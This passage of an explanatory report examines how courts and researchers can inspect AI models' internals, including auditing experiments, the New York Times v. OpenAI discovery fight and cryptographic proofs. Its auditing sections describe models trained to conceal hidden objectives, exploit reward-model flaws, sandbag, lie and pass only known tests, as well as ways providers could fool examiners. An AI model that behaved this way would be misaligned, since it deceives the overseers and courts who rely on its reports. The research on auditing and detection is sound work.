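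The Californian right has two large gaps. It covers only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making, so a business can avoid it by giving a qualified employee real authority to review and change each result. The privacy law also exempts personal information that banks handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, so the right will not cover most consumer loans. Rejected job applicants have more to gain, but their request goes to the employer, which may know only what its software vendor has disclosed. The dispute over records in *Mobley v. Workday* shows that vendors can disclose very little.

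## Auditing experiments: what access to internals adds

Refused applicants have no right to a model's weights, and how much they lose by this depends on what an expert could learn from the weights. Researchers have tried to measure what access adds by comparing examiners who have different kinds of access to the same model. They usually plant a fault in the model first, so that they know what the examiners should find. Most of these experiments test whether an examiner can detect something about a model, which is easier than explaining why it gave a particular answer.

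### A hidden objective and four teams

Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic ran the best-known experiment, a blind "auditing game" described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). A *reward model* is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and it usually has flaws that the language model can exploit. The researchers taught a language model about such flaws and trained it to exploit them and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who knew nothing about this training then looked for anything worrying.

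All three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the model's hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective. User persona sampling, a technique from this work, makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. It can work because training may have taught the model to hide its objective only in its replies.

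The game can't show whether access to the weights or to the training data made the difference, because no team had one without the other. A team with a good search tool and the right training documents might have found the objective without looking inside the model.

A rerun in July 2025 gives some evidence that interpretability tools and access to the training data both helped. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that played the same game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were both key to winning. But the researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

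Lindsey and colleagues found signs of the same kind of objective inside a model. Features representing reward-model flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the subject was unrelated. An examiner with only the weights might notice this, but the researchers already knew the model's objective.

### Internals without the training data

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave examiners no training data, which makes it easier to see what access to internals adds. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and had been trained not to confess it. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

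The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat interface and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which did not need access to the model's internals. That tool used a second model to write many different opening texts, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text instead of replying in a chat.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on versions with stronger training against confessing. With one tool, which changed the model's activations to make it more honest, success fell to 22.3% because the altered model often admitted to faults it didn't have. An expert who presented such a false confession in court could mislead the judge.

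The results partly reflect the agent's limited skill. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and often failed to follow up good evidence. One version of the audited model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A human expert might have connected those features to the cheating.

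The success of the best black-box tool also seems to have depended on the training data. Half of the versions had learned their behaviour from invented documents that described it, and the tool succeeded on those more than 80% of the time. These versions probably reproduced something close to the documents when left to continue a text freely. A provider could prevent this by accepting only ordinary chat messages.

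Activations also show only what a model computes on a particular run. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tested models trained to keep a fact secret. Examiners who could read the internals did better than those who saw only inputs and outputs, but other techniques worked better still. When an examiner asked about the secret directly, the model could decline to answer without using the secret, so the activations might not contain it. This is less of a problem for an expert who reruns a rejected loan application, because whatever inside the model led to the rejection must happen during that run.

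An examiner can also accuse an innocent provider. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared three honest models and two that "sandbagged", meaning that they performed worse on a test than they could. The team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The examiners had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes on activations.

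The examiners classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbaggers and accused all three honest models of sandbagging, mainly because they relied too heavily on transcripts. The probes correctly flagged a sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them. When the examiners were later allowed to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved honest models too. One team and five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but the game shows that a provider that knows the likely tests can easily mislead examiners who have access to activations.

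### Trading access against data and computing power

If providers refuse to open their models, an examiner might get the same result with more queries or more computing power. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho test when this works.

Their examiner is a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever the provider discloses and gives a verdict. They vary three resources:

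- **Access.** The probe sees only the model's output at first, then also its raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.
- **Data.** This is the number of queries or transcripts the examiner has.
- **Compute.** This is the size of the probe, measured by its number of adjustable parameters.

They train probes for every combination of the three and score them on unseen examples. They then chart the results, drawing contour lines through combinations that score equally well. If one line joins a point with high access and little data to one with low access and plenty of data, the examiner can substitute data for access.

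| Task | Models examined | Range of data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Data and compute |
| Detecting falsified answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | Access |
| Detecting lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | Access to one hidden layer |

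### Estimating a fairness gap

The fairness gap in this experiment is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average for group 1 − average for group 2|

Suppose a model approves 60% of loan applicants in one group and 45% in another, a gap of 15 percentage points. An examiner who estimates this gap from 50 applicants in each group gets a standard error of about 10 points, or about two-thirds of the gap. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the standard error falls to about 1 point.

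The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so access to its internals adds little. That access reduced the probe's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe was reasonably large.

The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* are trying to show a gap of this kind. Judging by these results, they were right to ask for many applicants' outcomes, and Workday's weights would have been a poor substitute.

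### Detecting falsified answers

Testing a model from outside relies on the provider returning the model's real answers. In the second experiment, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The developer chose a similar input on which the model made the opposite decision with about the same confidence. The examiner had to identify the false answers.

Goyal and colleagues measured success by *AUROC*, a score for how well a detector separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. With outputs alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or however large a probe they used. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains brought the average to roughly 0.69, better than chance but far from reliable. With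 these additions, more queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

The toy lending model in the opening section shows how internals can expose a false answer. Its unit 2 equals the number of late payments, plus 3 if the applicant lives in a flagged postcode, so it is never below 3 for those applicants. Suppose an examiner submits an application from a flagged postcode, and the provider hides the postcode's effect by returning "approve", copied from the run of an applicant who lives elsewhere. The examiner can't detect the swap from the answer alone. But if the provider also has to hand over the activations, and unit 2 is 1, the examiner can tell that the answer came from a different application.

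The developer in the experiment handed over real activations, though from the wrong input. A more determined developer could invent the activations. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder when the examiner sees many layers, but the examiner would then need a more sophisticated probe and many more samples.

The result for outputs alone also depends on the experiment's design, in which the examiner had no other source of answers and didn't know what the model would really decide. An examiner who could also submit the same application as an ordinary customer could compare the two answers. An expert with a working copy of the model could run the query again, but would have to be sure it was the model the lender used.

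### Detecting lies

The third experiment used transcripts from four language models with public weights. Each model had a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

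The AUROC, averaged over the four models, was:

| Transcripts | No hidden layers | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for the missing layer, so an examiner who can't get any internals can still get useful results by collecting thousands of labelled examples. Nearly all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. A provider might agree much more readily to disclose one layer than the whole model.

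The trade-off between data and access varied between models. With only the text of the reply, the AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral. Mistral's AUROC kept rising as the probe used deeper layers, and Mistral was also the only model for which more data could make up for having no access to layers. A regulator that tested one model and set the same level of access for all of them could easily require too much or too little.

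The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. In one of these tests, a model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question because the user had said they meant to cause harm. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on familiar kinds of lies and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More data often made the results on new kinds slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too.

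Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, which are absent when a model lies for another reason. An examiner in a real dispute rarely knows what kind of deception to look for, so 0.67 is the more realistic figure. A detector with that score rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply about two-thirds of the time. That might help an investigator decide where to look, but it would be weak evidence in court.

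### From detection to explanation

The classifiers in the first two experiments had five inputs and three small hidden layers, and Goyal and colleagues trained them on synthetic data. The lie detection experiment used much larger models, but they all have public weights and are weaker than the best closed models. The amount of access each task needs could be quite different for a commercial credit tool.

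Goyal and colleagues also tested no access beyond activations. Their probes did not have the weights or training data and could not change anything inside the model. The results therefore provide little evidence about activation patching or attribution graphs, the methods most likely to explain a decision.

Even a perfect probe would show only that a reply was a lie, not which computations produced the lie or why. A probe also has to be trained on labelled examples, so an expert who wanted one that recognises refusals caused by a postcode would need many refusals whose cause was already known. The obvious way to get them is to resubmit applications with different postcodes, but doing that for the disputed application would show whether the postcode changed the decision without any need for a probe.

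### What developers can explain with full access

Models are hard to explain even for their developers, who face no secrecy barrier. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found that attribution graphs gave results they judged satisfying for only about a quarter of their prompts. When the method worked, they could usually understand the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it could take longer. They also warned that an audit using their method would have a very significant chance of missing an important computation.

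Anthropic does not appear to have published a newer figure of this kind. The closest evidence from 2026 is discouraging, though it concerns different tools. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether tools that read activations help to explain ordinary behaviour. By their standard, a good explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes.

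An AI agent first looked for surprising responses, then edited the prompts to find what caused them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had caused the mistake, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

Karvonen and colleagues then showed another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes Claude could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. One was a sparse autoencoder, and the other two described the activations in ordinary language.

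None of the tools helped. On 1,294 questions about Gemma, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the settings, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Tests on a second model gave the same result. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever included a claim that one caused the other. One tool's output included such a claim for 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

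The experiment didn't test activation patching or attribution graphs. It left out patching because changing the activations comes close to making the edit and observing the result. The experiment therefore shows only that reading activations is a poor substitute for running an experiment, not that developers are unable to trace a decision.

This matters for what developers say about their own models. Anthropic, for example, often uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues wrote that causal claims based on the tools should count only as "suggestive evidence". They still see a use for the tools when no direct test is possible, such as for finding out whether a model suspected it was being tested. The behaviours in their study were simpler than most of those in system cards.

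The prompt-editing method did better than the tools at finding causes, and it needs only black-box access. Each investigation cost about $2 in fees for the investigating model, not counting the cost of running the model under study. A bank could afford to run one for every applicant who complains, if its contract allows the queries.

Asking the model to explain itself does not replace these tests. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits would change their own and each other's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The researchers found no sign that a model has private knowledge of its own workings that it could pass on to an applicant.

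### Which legal claims need internals

A mechanistic explanation requires access to internals, but Anthropic's results show that access alone is not enough. Casper and colleagues argue for access on broader grounds. A language model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so a black-box examiner finds only the problems they think to look for. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

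The main counter-argument is that many legal claims are about what a model does. A claim of disparate impact depends on who was rejected. An American lender has to name the factors that counted against an applicant, and can often find them by changing details in the application and seeing whether the decision changes. The patients suing UnitedHealth need to know whether a doctor really made the decision. According to Casper and colleagues, Google went further when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, saying there would always be better ways to check an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated. The fairness experiment partly supports Google's view, but the experiment on falsified answers shows that an examiner who sees only outputs has to trust whoever supplies them.

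The counter-argument is persuasive when the examiner can send enough queries to the version of the model that made the decision, and can trust the answers. Providers can prevent such querying by retiring the model or limiting queries. The counter-argument also fails when nobody can isolate the suspected cause by editing the input, as with a claim that a model behaved well only because it detected a test. For claims about a developer's intentions, training data and internal documents are likely to be better evidence than weights.

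The most useful order for the refused loan applicant would probably require the provider to keep the old version of the model and run a few hundred altered applications through it. The provider could also hand over some activations from those runs to make false answers easier to detect.

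## New York Times v. OpenAI and proposals for examining models in court

Courts have ordered AI developers to give opposing parties access to training data and users' conversations, but no public order appears to require inspection of a language model's weights. None of the cases that Cen and colleagues survey includes such an order. The most detailed record of a court-ordered inspection comes from the copyright lawsuit that the New York Times filed in December 2023 against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft.

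The Times alleges that OpenAI copied millions of the newspaper's articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT sometimes repeats them to users. OpenAI answers that training is fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent. Other publishers have sued too, and a federal court in Manhattan is hearing the cases together. District Judge Sidney Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules on most disputes over evidence.

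### Who searches the training data

In February 2024, the Times asked for documents showing to what extent its articles were in OpenAI's training data or inside the models. OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect the training data. That September, its lawyers told Wang that the company had no tools for searching the data efficiently, so the work would take either side a long time. Wang ordered the creation of a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers' lawyers and experts could run searches on computers that OpenAI provided.

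The publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026) in a later motion, counted nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. Then, on 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines. The Times said the searches had taken more than 150 hours. The recovered files had lost their names and folders, so the publishers could not use them to find where OpenAI had used their articles.

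OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* blames the Times. OpenAI says the Times requested a change to the machine, which wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive that the Times was wrongly using for storage. OpenAI also says that no data was lost and that the Times only had to rerun its searches. Both sides therefore agree that the folder structure disappeared. An expert examining a model's weights would probably need a similar arrangement, and could avoid this kind of dispute if a neutral party ran the machines and kept backups.

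After the erasure, the publishers argued that OpenAI should do the searching because it knew its own data. They sent it requests for admission, which are statements that the other side must admit or deny. OpenAI counted nearly 500 million of them and called the task unreasonable. The two sides eventually agreed that OpenAI would search for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles.

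Six-word matching finds copied sentences but misses paraphrases. It also produces false matches, because a phrase such as "according to a person familiar with" appears in many articles. The Times and the Daily News group used a stricter test when they later asked for judgment without a trial. An article counted only if 80% of its three-word sequences appeared in OpenAI's copy and the two texts shared a sequence of 16 words.

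By September 2026, the publishers' experts had concluded that OpenAI used 6.3 million of the 10.8 million works in dispute, according to figures from OpenAI's brief reported in PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The experts could reach that conclusion from the training data, without examining any weights.

The publishers now say much of this effort was unnecessary. In April 2026, an OpenAI engineer testified for a second time after Wang found him poorly prepared the first time. The News Plaintiffs allege he admitted that OpenAI had already used search tools, developed in a programme called Project Giraffe, to look for the publishers' content. OpenAI had earlier said the Giraffe tool did not do what the publishers were asking for. The key testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

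### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeats their articles to real users. They asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, but accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations.

In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI's alternative would have made the publishers rely on a search they couldn't check. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, Wang considered the chats relevant both to the alleged copying and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated its evidence. She found that removing the details and limiting access through a protective order would protect users' privacy. Stein upheld her rulings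 in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

The first version, delivered in December 2025, contained 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI supplied one with fewer redactions in January. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

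OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or 1.2 per million. The publishers' experts reported similarly low rates. At 1.2 per million, 10 billion conversations would still contain about 12,000 reproductions.

The publishers argue that the sample is unreliable. OpenAI replaced more than 1.7 million of the selected conversations, mostly because it had deleted them and partly because of processing errors. The count would double only if the replaced conversations contained another 24 reproductions, about twelve times the rate in the sample. This is possible if they differed from the rest, and the publishers say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched web pages. ChatGPT can presumably repeat an article it has just fetched more easily than one from its training data.

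The publishers also tested the models directly. PPC Land reports that their experts sent more than 250 million prompts, some to GPT models that OpenAI has never released. Few opponents of an AI company could afford black-box access on this scale. Such testing was also open to challenge. In March 2026, OpenAI asked for the prompts behind an exhibit in the Times's complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

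On 4 September 2026, all sides asked for judgment without a trial. They were still waiting for a decision on 2 November, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* that the Times has spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, including one against Perplexity. A person who was refused a loan could not afford comparable litigation.

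### Adverse inference

When a party loses or withholds evidence, a court can sometimes draw an *adverse inference*, which means assuming that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. In July 2026, the publishers asked Wang to find that ChatGPT's logs would have shown substantial and systematic copying. They also asked her to stop OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations and to make it pay some of their costs.

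The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after the lawsuit began, and that deletions continued after Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve them in May 2025. OpenAI publicly opposed the order, arguing that it forced the company to keep chats users had chosen to delete. The sanctions motion was still pending when the parties filed their September briefs.

Under Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party carelessly loses electronic evidence that it should have kept, the court may do only what is needed to repair the harm. It can presume that the lost evidence was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. If a party disobeys an order to produce evidence, however, the court can treat disputed facts as established without finding that intent. The publishers rely on both parts of the rule.

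An adverse inference could help the refused loan applicant if the lender deliberately destroyed the records of her application. The court might presume that her postcode had counted against her, though nobody would learn how the model had used it. She would find it harder to get this inference if the provider had deleted the old model and she was suing only the lender, because courts generally penalise parties for the loss of evidence they controlled.

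### The privatization of proof

Cen and colleagues use the term *privatization of proof* for disputes in which a private company controls the evidence and can demand that challengers justify their access to it, even though only the evidence could supply that justification, as happened in *Chubbs*. They add that, besides access to the model, developers usually have more data, documentation, usage logs, expertise, computing power and software tools than the people challenging them.

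The Times could partly avoid this problem because ChatGPT is a public product. The newspaper's lawyers collected examples of copied text before they sued, which gave them a reason to ask for more evidence. By contrast, someone who is refused a loan usually has only that one decision and can't query the lender's system.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges. The first part compares what each side has. A request fails if the person making it can already prove their claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the company has. Their survey includes a case where no order could produce the evidence, because the tenant-screening company CoreLogic recorded race only for applicants it had matched to a criminal record and so had no data for comparing rejection rates across all applicants.

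The second part compares benefit and risk. The judge divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk to the company, and does the same for the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high. These invented numbers apply the test to the refused applicant:

| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum: queries to the model version that made the decision, with the lender's instructions | 20 | 10 | 2 | Baseline |
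| More queries, with some activations from each run | 60 | 20 | 3 | Passes |
| A copy of the weights | 80 | 100 | 0.8 | Fails |
| Supervised experiments on the weights at the provider's office | 80 | 32 | 2.5 | Passes |

In the third part, the company can propose a substitute, such as a sandbox or a smaller set of records. The substitute must let the applicant prove the same claim and must not lower the ratio of benefit to risk accepted in the second part. An offer with a benefit of 60 and a risk of 15 would meet the second condition, since its ratio is 4. An offer of documents with a benefit of 10 and a risk of 1 has a ratio of 10, but would fail if the documents couldn't prove the claim. A company that cares most about secrecy may accept an adverse inference rather than give access.

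The last row of the table points to a weakness in the order of the steps. A request for a copy of the weights fails in the second part, before the judge considers safeguards that would reduce the risk, so the applicant's lawyer would have to include the safeguards in the request from the start.

Measuring the benefit is a bigger problem. Cen and colleagues define it as what the person would have to spend to reproduce the access, and the risk as the possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. If a model cost $100 million to train, and a leak would cost its developer $1 billion but has a 1% chance of happening, the benefit is $100 million and the risk is $10 million. The ratio would be 10 however little the weights would help to prove the claim. Judges would do better to ask how much the access would improve the evidence, although they could not put a precise number on that.

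Even with rough numbers, the test would make judges consider the risk of a particular kind of access instead of accepting or rejecting a secrecy claim as a whole. Wang's court reached a similar result without the test, since the publishers got searches of the training data and a sample of conversations.

### When a claim would depend on internals

Cen and colleagues expect a request for weights to fail in their main example, in which a publisher accuses a developer of copying its articles. The developer says its model only predicted ordinary journalistic language. The publisher could test this by comparing models of similar size released before and after an article appeared. If only the later models can reproduce the article, ordinary prediction is an unlikely explanation. This requires querying the older models or, if the developer has retired them, searching the training data.

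In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of German song lyrics, relying on the fact that simple prompts produced the lyrics, although a claim that a model contains a copy seems to depend more directly on the weights. Output probabilities can provide more precise evidence. In a 2025 study of books, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues calculated how likely a model was to continue a passage word for word. For a passage of 50 word fragments to appear at least half the time, the model must give each correct fragment an average probability of about 98.6%, since 0.986⁵⁰ is roughly 0.5. An examiner could do this calculation with grey-box access.

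The weights are essential if the claim is that a competitor stole them. An expert would compare the two models' weights, which should be close if one model is a lightly retrained copy of the other and very different if the companies trained them separately. A request to inspect both sets of weights would pass the three-part test because that is the minimum access the claim needs.

The refused applicant's claim could also depend on the model's internals if she alleged that it had inferred her ethnicity from her postcode and lowered her rating because of it. Changing the postcode would show that it affected the rating, but not whether it did so through an inference about ethnicity. An expert would have to find where the model represents ethnicity, alter that representation, and see whether the rating changed.

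The provider could reply that the experiment would probably fail, which would be a good reason to refuse under the first part of the test. A judge could settle the point with a small pilot. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case, the judge had a sample of old backup tapes restored before deciding whether to order the rest, and then divided the cost between the two sides. An expert could similarly try the method on ten decisions whose causes are already known.

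### Court-appointed experts and special masters

Experts for the parties made the inspections in *Flores* and the Times case. A federal judge can also appoint someone who works for neither side. This can be an expert witness, under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, or a *special master*, who carries out part of the court's own work, under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure.

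| | Party's expert | Court-appointed expert | Special master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The party | The judge, who may ask both sides for names | The judge, after hearing both sides |
| Who pays | The party | In most civil cases, the parties, in shares the judge sets | The parties, in shares the judge sets, or a fund the court controls |
| Main task | Supporting the party's case with evidence | Investigating a question and testifying about it | Managing a task such as an inspection, and making rulings or recommendations |
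| Access to secrets | Whatever the protective order allows | Whatever the judge orders | Whatever the judge orders |
| Who can challenge the work | The other side | Both sides, who can question the expert under oath | Both sides, by objecting to the judge |

Public funds pay for a court-appointed expert in criminal cases. In a civil case, a judge could make the provider pay most of the fee, which would help an applicant who can't afford an expert.

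Judges seldom use Rule 706. In a 1993 survey for the Federal Judicial Center, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that only about one in five federal trial judges had ever appointed an expert under it. Judges said they preferred to let each side present its own case, and had trouble finding suitable experts and arranging payment. Judges also often realised too late that they needed help.

Judges have occasionally appointed their own experts. In the 1990s, Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of scientists to assess whether silicone breast implants caused disease. In *Oracle v. Google*, Judge William Alsup appointed the economist James Kearl because the two sides' estimates of damages were so far apart.

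Special masters are also unusual, and their powers have limits. In 1997, a judge asked the law professor Lawrence Lessig to investigate and propose findings on the central issues in a government case against Microsoft. An appeals court ended the appointment the next year because the judge could not delegate those issues against Microsoft's wishes. Appointing a master only to supervise an inspection would be much less open to that objection.

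Such a person could have helped in the Times case. The News Plaintiffs say they filed at least fourteen motions and attended eleven hearings to get the evidence. A central question was whether OpenAI could search its own data, and an engineer with access to its systems might have answered it in days.

A provider has less reason to fear a neutral expert than one hired by its opponent, and a neutral expert has less reason to favour either side. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 the publishers withdrew an important study after it emerged that their lawyers had helped fund it without disclosing this. A neutral expert can also protect a party's case from its lawyers' mistakes. In a lawsuit over Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud, the judge barred the claimants' algorithm expert from testifying because their lawyers had not followed the disclosure rules.

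But a neutral expert can be wrong, and a jury may trust the mistake more because the judge chose the expert. This danger is serious with language models, since experienced examiners have wrongly concluded that models were hiding their abilities. A neutral expert also has no duty to look for the explanation that would help the applicant most.

The best arrangement would probably use both kinds of expert. Each side's expert could list experiments, and a neutral expert could run them on the real model and report the results to both sides. The applicant's expert might request a hundred changes of postcode, while the provider's might add changes that should make no difference. Nobody working for the applicant would need to handle the weights, but her expert could still challenge the method.

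### Proposed Rule 707 and bills on trade secrets

The federal judiciary has proposed a new rule of evidence, Rule 707, for machine-generated results that a party offers without an expert witness. The results would have to meet the standard that Rule 702 sets for human experts, which includes sufficient data and reliable methods. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the usual timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

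Rule 707 would stop a party from avoiding scrutiny by presenting a program's answer without anyone to defend it. It would have made little difference in the TrueAllele cases, where Mark Perlin or another expert usually testified. It would not apply to the refused loan, because the applicant is challenging the model's output as a decision and nobody is offering it as evidence of some other fact. The rule would not give anyone a right to source code or weights.

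The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a bill in Congress, would stop the owners of forensic software from using trade-secret privilege to keep evidence from criminal defendants. It would also set federal testing standards. Representative Mark Takano introduced versions in 2019, 2021 and 2024, but none became law.

A 2019 Idaho law went further, but only for tools that assess defendants before trial. It lets the public inspect the records used to build and validate these tools, and it bars their makers and users from citing trade secrecy to resist discovery in a criminal case. None of these measures would help in a private dispute over a loan.

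### Checking that it is the same model

An expert's findings are useful only if the model on the test machine is the one that made the decision. A provider that has since updated its model could supply the wrong version by accident or on purpose. The simplest safeguard is an early court order to keep the old weights, the surrounding software, the lender's instructions and the exact input.

The expert can then compare the retained model with the lender's past records. Suppose the lender saved 200 applications and their ratings. If a substitute model would rate 2% of applications differently, the chance that all 200 match is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. The expert has to allow for small differences, because some systems choose words at random and the order in which a chip adds numbers can change a result slightly. A provider that knew which applications the expert would use could train a substitute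 to match them.

A *cryptographic commitment* offers stronger evidence. Before using a model, the provider runs its weights file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and finding another file with the same string is practically impossible. The provider gives the string to the lender or a regulator but keeps the weights. In a dispute, an expert recalculates the string from the retained file and checks whether it matches the original.

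The provider can commit to the instructions and the cut-off in the same way, but must add a long random number before hashing them. Otherwise, anyone could discover a cut-off between 0 and 100 by hashing all 101 possibilities and looking for the match.

A matching string proves that the file hasn't changed, but not that it produced the disputed rating. The provider might have committed to one model and used another. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The provider could use one to prove that the committed weights, given this application and these instructions, produce a rating of 41. The applicant's expert could check the proof without seeing the weights. In their 2017 article *Accountable Algorithms*, Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed using commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to make automated decisions accountable.

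These proofs require far more computing than running the model. The 2024 zkLLM paper reported that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters took up to 15 minutes and produced a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. If the time grew in proportion to size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 19 hours. Newer systems are faster. Most proof systems also have to replace the model's usual arithmetic with a rounded version, so the provider must show that the rounding doesn't change the rating.

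Nineteen hours would be far too long to spend on every loan application, but could be acceptable for the few that end up in court. The provider would have to make the commitment before the dispute, and the lender would need a reliable record of the input and the rating.

Such a proof would confirm where the rating of 41 came from but wouldn't explain the rating. The provider could also prove what the same weights produce when the postcode changes. This would rule out the falsified answers that Goyal and colleagues studied, so a court could rely on these tests without anyone outside the company seeing the weights.

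## Access for outside researchers: proposals and the METR investigations of 2026

AI developers already let a few outsiders study their closed models without a court order, mainly to find out whether the models are dangerous. The outsiders don't receive a copy of the weights. Some of these arrangements could allow the experiments that a mechanistic explanation needs, but most evaluators so far have had to work from outputs and documents.

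### Access without a copy

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is about how to release AI safely, not how to explain its decisions. A model's weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. A developer that publishes the weights can't take them back, and anyone can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers, it can let people use the model, monitor what they do, and withdraw permission. Shevlane compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building.

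An ordinary chatbot account fits that description, but Shevlane also suggested two ways to study a private model's internals. Researchers could write an analysis program for the developer to run on the model, and the developer would send back the results. Or the developer could open more of its interface to trusted researchers who promise not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. Shevlane left open how much detail would be safe, for example whether researchers could examine single neurons or only whole layers.

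Others have since proposed secure rooms and evaluators who work inside the company. The table shows which of the four methods from the opening section each arrangement allows.

| Arrangement | Methods it permits | What the researcher takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the researcher's program | All four, if the developer agrees to run them | That the developer ran the program unaltered on the right model and returned all the results |
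| An interface that shows activations | Probes, and sparse autoencoders if it supplies activations in bulk | That the activations come from the right model and the right input |
| A secure room with a working copy | All four, if the rules let researchers run their own code | That the copy is the model customers use |
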